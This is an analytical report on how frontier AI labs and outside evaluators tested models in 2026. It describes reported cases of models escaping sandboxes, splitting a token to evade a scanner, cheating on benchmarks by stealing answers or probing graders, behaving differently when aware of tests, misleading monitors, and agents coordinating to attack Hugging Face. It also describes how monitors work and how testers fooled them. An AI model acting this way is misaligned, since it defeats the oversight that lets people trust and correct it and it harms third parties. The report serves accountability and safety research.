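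The dismissals may also affect what evaluators are willing to share. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that used to be normal, and no longer knew which contacts with outside experts the company allowed. OpenAI says it encourages internal debate and forgives mistakes made in good faith. But a written rule on which documents evaluators may send to outside testers would help them more than forgiveness afterwards. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for such a rule, and examine the investigation's evidence without making it public.

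## Repeating an evaluation for every release, or assessing continuously

Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have to test the next model within weeks. They can't design a new evaluation each time, so they reuse most of the last one: the test suite, the software that runs it, the testers, the thresholds for deciding which scores matter, and the report template. Some of these carry over to a new model much better than others.

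### What carries over to the next model

The software is the easiest part to reuse, because a program that gives a model a task and records what the model does usually needs few changes for a new model. METR has built a platform called Hawk for running large numbers of tests on AI agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says it has released the code for others, including at least one government unit.

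Report templates are also fairly reusable from one release to the next. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, OpenAI updated its answers to a newer questionnaire instead of starting again. This saves both sides time, but a developer who edits old answers may overlook one that is no longer true.

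Adding researchers is harder than reusing code. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider it was struggling to hire enough researchers. Thresholds also change when their definitions do, and Anthropic revised the definition of its threshold for AI research twice in 2026.

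The tests are the part most likely to fail. METR's main suite has 228 tasks. METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so one more success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR no longer gives precise estimates above 16 hours.

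METR adds that the suite could still show that a model was far ahead of its public rivals. A lab can therefore still use a saturated suite to detect a large jump, but not to measure its size. The Frontier Model Forum says developers typically respond to saturation by writing harder variants or finding new tasks. For tasks of this length, someone may have to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes a person. Evaluators also have to run older models on the new tasks before they can compare them with newer models.

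A suite can also fail because people start using models in a new way. OpenAI trained a model to work alone for very long periods and let some of its staff use it under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports failures that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post an experiment's results only on Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions said to submit them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and used it to upload the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead of looking for a way around the sandbox.

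In another session, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Each step could pass a test that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When it replayed a small set of the bad sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of those was an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing environments, which an outsider might have rated as more severe. OpenAI says that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but tests built from known failures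 are best at catching the same failures again.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even tests that are hard enough and well matched to how people use the model can give no usable result if the model cheats. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid programs in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

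METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest put it far ahead of every model METR had measured. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work for one person.

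The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 2/10, or 20%. If the evaluators exclude the attempts that involved cheating, it is 2/5, or 40%. If cheating counts as success, it is 7/10, or 70%. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so this model's horizon is below 40 hours under the first two methods and above 40 hours under the third. When models rarely cheated, all three methods would have given nearly the same result.

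METR's usual rule counts these attempts as failures, which makes sense because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly and found cheating easier, in which case the rule underestimates it. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Counting them as successes measures a different skill, breaking into test software, which is also worth knowing about.

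METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well have been the best evidence available, but it meant that an outside assessment, which is supposed to check the developer's figures, had to rely partly on them.

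According to METR, the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be due to the test suite. Evaluators can close the loopholes and write stricter instructions, but as with harder tasks, the new results would not be directly comparable with those of older models, which were tested on the looser version.

Cheating that testers notice is easier to deal with than good behaviour that a model shows only because it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of test awareness rising from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models, and says models search for files with names like "grader.py". In the experiments it describes, models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test, and less when researchers increased it. A reassuring result may therefore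 show only how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), where Hobbhahn works, argues that this is why outside evaluators need deeper access.

### How long testing takes

OpenAI had reportedly cut its safety tests from months to days by April 2025. For 2026, the best evidence on time and staff comes from outside evaluators. METR lists two exercises in which people tried to get past a lab's systems for monitoring its AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems, and a METR employee and one person from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. METR also studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using data the company provided over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The longest planned exercise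 is Apollo Research's at OpenAI, with a team of six over four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Outside work in 2026 | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test of an early Claude Mythos Preview (METR) | not stated | "limited time window" in March |
| Attack on Anthropic's monitoring (METR) | 1 | 3 weeks |
| Attack on OpenAI's monitoring (METR and Redwood) | 2 | 3 weeks |
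| Study of AI research at Anthropic (METR) | not stated | about 11 weeks |
| Assessment inside OpenAI (Apollo) | 6 | 4 months |

Only the first of these tested a particular new model, and its figure is the vaguest. Apollo's plan comes to about 104 person-weeks, 35 times the work on Anthropic's monitoring. Work on that scale can't fit between two flagship releases eight weeks apart.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's summary lists what OpenAI provided (the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a software setup guide) but gives no number of days. METR published it on 26 June, the same day as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners, before the general release on 9 July. Those 13 days were a chance to find problems before everyone had the model, although the partners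 presumably wanted to use it rather than test it.

METR now seems to spend less of its effort on single releases. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports for 2025 and two for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic released twelve flagships from February to mid-November 2026, and only Sol is on the list. Outsiders may still have examined the other eleven, since METR measured some other models without writing a full report, and other organisations test models too. But METR, one of the best-known outside evaluators, evidently can't or doesn't want to repeat its full evaluation for every release.

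Labs now also have to wait for secure systems on which to run tests. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI raised its security requirements for the systems that train and test its strongest models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some tests of GPT-6 Astra met the new standard in August, but a significant number of training and testing jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved them. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move. Evaluators may therefore have to wait several weeks before testing a model they have already received.

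### Shortcuts and what they miss

Labs save the most time by automating tests, but automated benchmarks are a weaker guide to real danger than studies with people. Scores can depend on how a question is phrased, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same question in several ways. Software that only checks whether an answer is correct also gives full marks for a stolen answer, which produced the estimate of more than 270 hours for Sol.

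Somebody has to read what the model did as well as mark its answer, and labs increasingly give that job to other models. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of its reasoning found many cases of cheating, and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI uses its own models to watch all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and all its evaluations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the sequence:

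1. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. Reviewer models examine its reasoning and its use of tools.
3. Investigating agents can read the full record and decide whether a person should step in.
4. A human responder receives the alert and takes action.

The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs, according to Help Net Security. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, explains that the company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training and testing environments. Human testers could hardly read every session or attack these environments continuously.

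When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the attack and knew what to look for.

Two experiments by people give a better idea of the system's weaknesses. In the first, a METR researcher played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes. Current models write out much of their thinking, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do the same. This holds only while models continue to reason in text that monitors can read. In the second experiment, which METR published in October 2026, testers from METR and Redwood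 found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. A reviewer model may also have the same blind spots as the model it reviews, especially if the same lab trained both in similar ways.

Another shortcut is to reuse the results from a similar model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a lab can show that the new model is weaker than one already judged safe, or argue that it is about as capable as a model that was safe because of its safeguards and that it will have similar safeguards. Either way, the lab has to prompt both models in the same way, make sure that neither was trained on the questions, and distinguish between a model that can't answer and one that refuses to.

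The argument can fail when a model improves in one narrow field. Two models may score nearly the same in science and mathematics even though one is much better at a laboratory technique that matters for weapons. The Forum suggests asking specialists to look for such cases, which reduces the time saved.

Evaluators can also start on an earlier checkpoint, so that their test software works and their questions are ready when the final one arrives. If post-training then changes what the model refuses or teaches it to use a new tool, the team can repeat the automated tests overnight, but it probably won't repeat a three-week study with novices in a laboratory. Instead, it has to argue that the change could not affect the study's results, and the developers who made the change know the most about it.

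### Why testing the final model may be too late

An earlier checkpoint may also be worth testing for its own sake. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is an inadequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous while still in the lab. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, got out of its sandbox while only the company's staff were using it. OpenAI's legal framework nevertheless applies mainly to models deployed externally, and covers internal use only in cases where a model might get around human oversight.

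Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a more specific argument about scheming, which Apollo defines as an AI secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want and deliberately hiding its intentions or abilities from them. According to Apollo, a scheming model can escape detection only if it meets two conditions. It must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does so visibly while its developers have effective oversight, and its reasoning must be too obscure for testers to work out how it would act in other situations. If either condition fails, testers can find evidence of scheming in the final checkpoint.

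An earlier checkpoint might reveal a goal that the final one hides. Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes in its reasoning that it will behave well for now to avoid being changed. The developers notice and train it on examples with better reasoning, and the remarks disappear. The model may have lost the goal, or it may only have stopped writing about it. Someone who tests only the final checkpoint can't easily tell which, but someone who also has the earlier checkpoint and a record of the correction at least knows that the goal may remain.

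Apollo worries most about many such corrections in succession. Each may be reasonable, but together they select for a model that no longer shows the signs developers look for. METR has a similar concern about Sol's successors. It found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because the misbehaviour suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

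Apollo proposes three kinds of examination:

- Evaluators test intermediate checkpoints. They can send their tests to the developer, who runs them and returns the results, or they can use the checkpoints directly and follow up anything odd.
- They inspect the training data, to see whether training rewarded the bad behaviour and whether it came from one faulty dataset or from pressures across hundreds of training tasks.
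- They review a log of what the developers noticed during training and what they changed in response.

Apollo admits that the argument is uncertain. Nobody has yet seen a fully scheming model outside experiments, so nobody knows how to test for one even with perfect access. Scheming might also be undetectable at every stage, in which case testing earlier checkpoints wouldn't help. Apollo also intends to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading labs that they need them.

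The safety policies that METR compared in an early edition of its survey typically called for evaluations during training and after deployment, as well as on the finished model. If the danger is that a customer might use the model to make a weapon, the final checkpoint with its real safeguards is the right thing to test, because that is what the customer gets. The argument against final tests is strongest for dangers that arise inside the lab and for models that might hide what they are like.

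### Three ways to assess between releases

If labs don't tie testing to releases, they need another way to decide when to test. An early approach was to use the size of the training run. OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests at least every time effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, according to a forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*. An eightfold increase would therefore require at least three rounds of tests. But a model can change a great deal without much additional computing power, for example when developers connect it to a new tool. Labs and evaluators have since tried other approaches.

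Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a fixed schedule, every three to six months. At the 2026 pace, it releases an average of 1.5 to 3 flagship models per report. The schedule gives the company's experts time to ask about all its models together before executives decide which plans can go ahead.

The disadvantage is that the information gets old. If a report takes *D* months to prepare and another comes out every *T* months, the information in the latest report is on average *D* + *T*/2 months old. If preparation takes one month (an invented figure), the average age is two and a half months for quarterly reports and four months for half-yearly ones. Outside reviews take longer still. METR's November review of the August report's section on automated research came out 113 days after the date of the models it covered. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and it released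 Fable 5.2 four days later. The review came too late to influence any of those launches, though it could still influence the next report.

More time doesn't guarantee a better argument either. In May METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model revealed little about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It added that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and few other readers could therefore have checked it.

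OpenAI's safety cases are tied to stages of the work. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. Whoever writes a safety case has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, whereas someone who runs a standard test suite can report the scores without doing so.

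On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that apply this idea to reinforcement learning, covering how a lab trains a model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommendations. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which they stop. The automated graders that give out rewards should not see the model's reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its thoughts from them. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

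The guidelines don't cover internal or public deployment, and OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it was still building towards. By 18 November it said it had introduced them. It also said that a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from internal use to outside customers. OpenAI may take these decisions to its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board committee. The word "may" leaves open who decides when it does not.

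Continuous assessment can affect whether a model is trained at all, long before there is a final checkpoint to test. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller runs and tests to gather "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security quotes it. But OpenAI's own staff set the conditions and judged whether the company had met them. OpenAI has since asked METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run from outside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

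**METR's company-wide assessment** covers everything a lab does with its models internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR considered whether each company's internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies which confidential facts it could use, and published a joint report in May, nine weeks after the period it covered.

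A second exercise, at Anthropic from August to October, shows what this approach can add. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that six weeks before, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The two estimates are compatible, since METR's range went from 1.3 to 3. Thezvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress had kept its old pace, apart from a jump at Mythos. The unreleased models' scores made that argument much harder to believe, and an evaluator who waits for each release doesn't have those scores.

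No decision depends on METR's procedure, which is its weakness. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said the work would inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risks. None of the four companies had to wait for the result before training or releasing anything, and any of them could have left the pilot without METR disclosing that it had left.

| | What triggers it | Who does it | What it decides |
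|---|---|---|---|
| Test of each release | A release candidate | The lab's evaluators, sometimes with outsiders | Safeguards and release of one model |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | The calendar, every three to six months | Anthropic's experts; outsiders review some sections | Whether plans for training and deployment go ahead |
| OpenAI's safety case | A training run or the move to a new stage | OpenAI's staff, with outside assessments alongside | Whether to train the model or let more people use it |
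| METR's company-wide assessment | An agreement with the companies, repeated periodically | METR | Nothing directly; it informs the companies, governments and the public |

Apollo argues that examining a training run needn't delay a release, because evaluators can work while the training continues. It also proposes keeping early assessments off the release schedule, so that evaluators can learn how to do them. This makes the idea easier for labs to accept, but if a release doesn't have to wait for the findings, they may come too late to affect it.

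A lab that stopped testing individual releases would depend on scheduled assessments to catch sudden changes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing when the risk is likely to have risen: when a model beats the previous best scores during training or in use, when a developer adds a tool or allows customers to train the model further, or when someone else publishes a better way to draw out the model's abilities. The last can happen when a lab has no release planned and its next report is months away, so the lab would need evaluators with time to spare and access to a model they had already approved.

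## Accidents during evaluations in 2026, and who was responsible for what

Testing a model more often also means running it more often without its safeguards. In a cybersecurity test, evaluators let the model attack computers set up for the purpose and rely mainly on isolation to protect all other computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into real companies' systems during such a test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar accidents in the following weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

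### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But the agents shared an internal service for downloading software, which they turned into a message board and later used to reach the internet.

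Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The test's design contributed to this. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had done it. They searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about this check, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one.

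The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has described no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network | On-call responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop |
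| 4–5 July | The download service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing, as nobody had noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, as nobody had noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
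| 19–20 July | A security tool raised an alert about activity against OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them with the attack |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in, and 23 days from the June alert, to realise that its own agents might be responsible. The July alert came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed the attack first but did not know whose model was behind it.

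OpenAI does not name the team that ran ExploitGym or the team that maintained its isolation. Its security staff received alerts about suspicious network activity. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

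By 27 June, the on-call responders knew which test was causing the trouble and that its agents were communicating. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Information was therefore lost within the incident response, as well as between the team that saw the problem in May and the people responsible for security.

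The staff who trained the research model also had a part in this. OpenAI later found that during one training run, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when their intended tools didn't work. Some earned rewards for tasks completed this way, which encouraged the behaviour. The research model had also been in training while agents were using the first message board. The evaluators therefore tested a model whose worst behaviour had gone unnoticed in training, in an environment that depended on the same download service.

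Almost everything known about these staff decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The scope covered what the agents did and why, but not the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

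Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its origins in training and whether the remedies would work, could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

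OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a contractor that builds cybersecurity tests for several labs.

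Anthropic told the models in its instructions they had no internet access, but the environments were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says neither company knew until July. It accepts that either company could have prevented the accidents by checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests as they ran.

The earliest of the six runs took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

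Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. According to its follow-up assessment, the first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, and found no other case as severe.

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the event. If reviewers read a random share *s* of the 141,006 runs, the chance that they miss all six break-ins is about (1 − *s*)⁶. If they read 10%, that chance is 53%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 39%, or some 55,000 transcripts. They would also have to recognise the problem when they saw it, which would be hard in these cases because a cybersecurity test is full of attacks that the evaluators want to see.

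Automated reviewers can read more, but models can mislead them. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the first three incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this claim as true. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions during a test reliably caught such behaviour.

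In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had received false information. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous.

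Under the July explanation, the people who set up the tests were mainly responsible for the accidents. Under the later one, responsibility also falls on the people who trained the models and the evaluators who had checked the models' behaviour. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether it was real. Still, Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

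### One contractor for several labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each said that their models reached the public internet during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. CyberScoop reports that the OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face attack, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models involved in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Irregular has not said how many incidents there were, so other customers may have been affected.

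In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it invented a company name for one exercise without noticing that a little-known website already used it. Several customers' models attacked the real site in a small fraction of runs. Irregular traces the problem to this one scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the fault lay in how Irregular's environments were connected, and changing the name would not have been enough.

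Labs that share a contractor can all be affected by its mistakes. Suppose each contractor has a 5% chance of building an environment with a serious fault. If three labs use different contractors whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one lab is affected is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and the chance that all three are affected is 1 in 8,000. If all three labs use the same environment, both chances are 5%. Sharing therefore makes it less likely that any lab has an accident, but a single fault can affect every lab at once.

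Sharing also lets one customer find a fault for the others. Irregular disabled the affected test after working on the problem with one customer. But the earliest known incident was in January, so no customer found the fault for months. Each may have assumed that the contractor or another customer had already checked.

The copied set-up also didn't clearly define how the contractor's work fitted with the labs'. Irregular decided what the environment was connected to and Anthropic described those connections to the model, but nobody compared the description with the actual connections. Irregular says internet access is sometimes essential for a realistic test, so it can't remove the connection from every copy. It now plans to document the set-up and assumptions of each exercise with its customers. It also wants to recheck exercises before each run, because someone may have registered one of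 the invented website names since the last run.

The schedule left little time for such checks. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison. In Anthropic's four incidents, a single run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the results are due in 48 hours, a 34-hour run leaves at most 14 hours for someone to read what the model did.

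External evaluators can have such accidents too. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the Institute's tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misunderstanding about the connection did not cause the accident.

### Pauses and transfers of staff

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped work with the research model's family over the next few days, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. In August, while reinforcement learning was paused, OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. In September it again paused training of its most capable systems.

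OpenAI also extended its monitoring to evaluations of its strongest models and changed who must act on a warning. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is drafting rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly halted internal ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), both had resumed by 31 August. Outside testers must now have the model try to escape its sandbox, under supervision, before the real test begins. They must also make sure the tasks can be solved, state which systems are in scope, and monitor the test as it runs. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks,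 and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a security drive, not in response to these accidents. The drive began in early April, after the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also moved from training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

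The drive transferred many staff and improved many of Anthropic's systems, but its plan did not include evaluations. The company admits that the drive missed them, "and third-party evaluations above all". The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July happened in the month the drive began.

### Too much distance, or too little checking

One explanation for the accidents is that evaluators and security staff worked too far apart. This fits what happened at OpenAI, where a team had seen the message board in May but the leaders responsible for security still didn't know about it in July. OpenAI also had suitable monitoring tools but had not extended them to these evaluations. Anthropic's security drive had a similar gap. The company's misunderstanding with Irregular is an even clearer case, because the people who wrote the instructions and the people who controlled the connection worked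 for different companies.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June is harder to explain this way. The security responders had traced the activity to the right evaluation and still advised that it could continue. They had the basic facts, though closer contact might have helped them understand the danger. OpenAI's merger of safety and research became public only on 10 July, so it probably doesn't explain the earlier mistakes either.

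The other explanation is that no independent reviewer was checking the evaluators' work. Anthropic's staff found the first three incidents only after a competitor's disclosure, and the fourth while preparing for an outside investigation. Without knowing much about how the models work, a reviewer could have checked Irregular's connections against Anthropic's instructions, or asked why ExploitGym contained so many tasks that no model had solved.

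A reviewer would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown weaknesses. Human review also failed at Anthropic in the spring, when reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. Evaluators outside the labs need someone to check them too, as the cases of Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute show.

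Several facts that would help to decide between the explanations are still unknown:

- whether the same people at OpenAI ran ExploitGym and maintained its isolation, and who validated the sandbox;
- which team saw the message board in May, and whom it told;
- whether the on-call responders could stop a test themselves or only give advice;
- whether the launch of GPT-5.6 affected any decisions, since the June alert came one day after its limited release and the tests resumed two days before its general release;
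- what Anthropic and Irregular had agreed about internet access, and whether they had put it in writing.

On the present evidence, distance explains most of what went wrong between Anthropic and Irregular, and the problems took months to discover because there was too little checking. At OpenAI, distance explains the missing monitors and the lost warning from May, but the June decision seems to have resulted more from having no clear rule for when a test must stop. OpenAI's new rule would have required responders in any department to pause the test if they couldn't dismiss a severe alert as false. But someone still has to decide which alerts are severe, and the people on duty did not think the June alert justified stopping an evaluation.

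## Outside evaluators inside the labs, and audits required by law

In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab for an outside body and have access to the lab's internal systems. Dario Amodei made the pledge for Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to thezvi, Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies described access like an employee's, which goes much further than letting a tester try a finished model.

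### Why the labs promised to admit outsiders

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish all the evidence behind them. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator inside the company can read this evidence and publish a reasoned conclusion without revealing it.

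Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for outside evaluators to work inside labs. It argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and nobody could have learned that by sending questions to the finished model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it stood to gain if labs agreed.

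The labs also have a commercial reason to use external evaluators. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, AI companies present them as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down.

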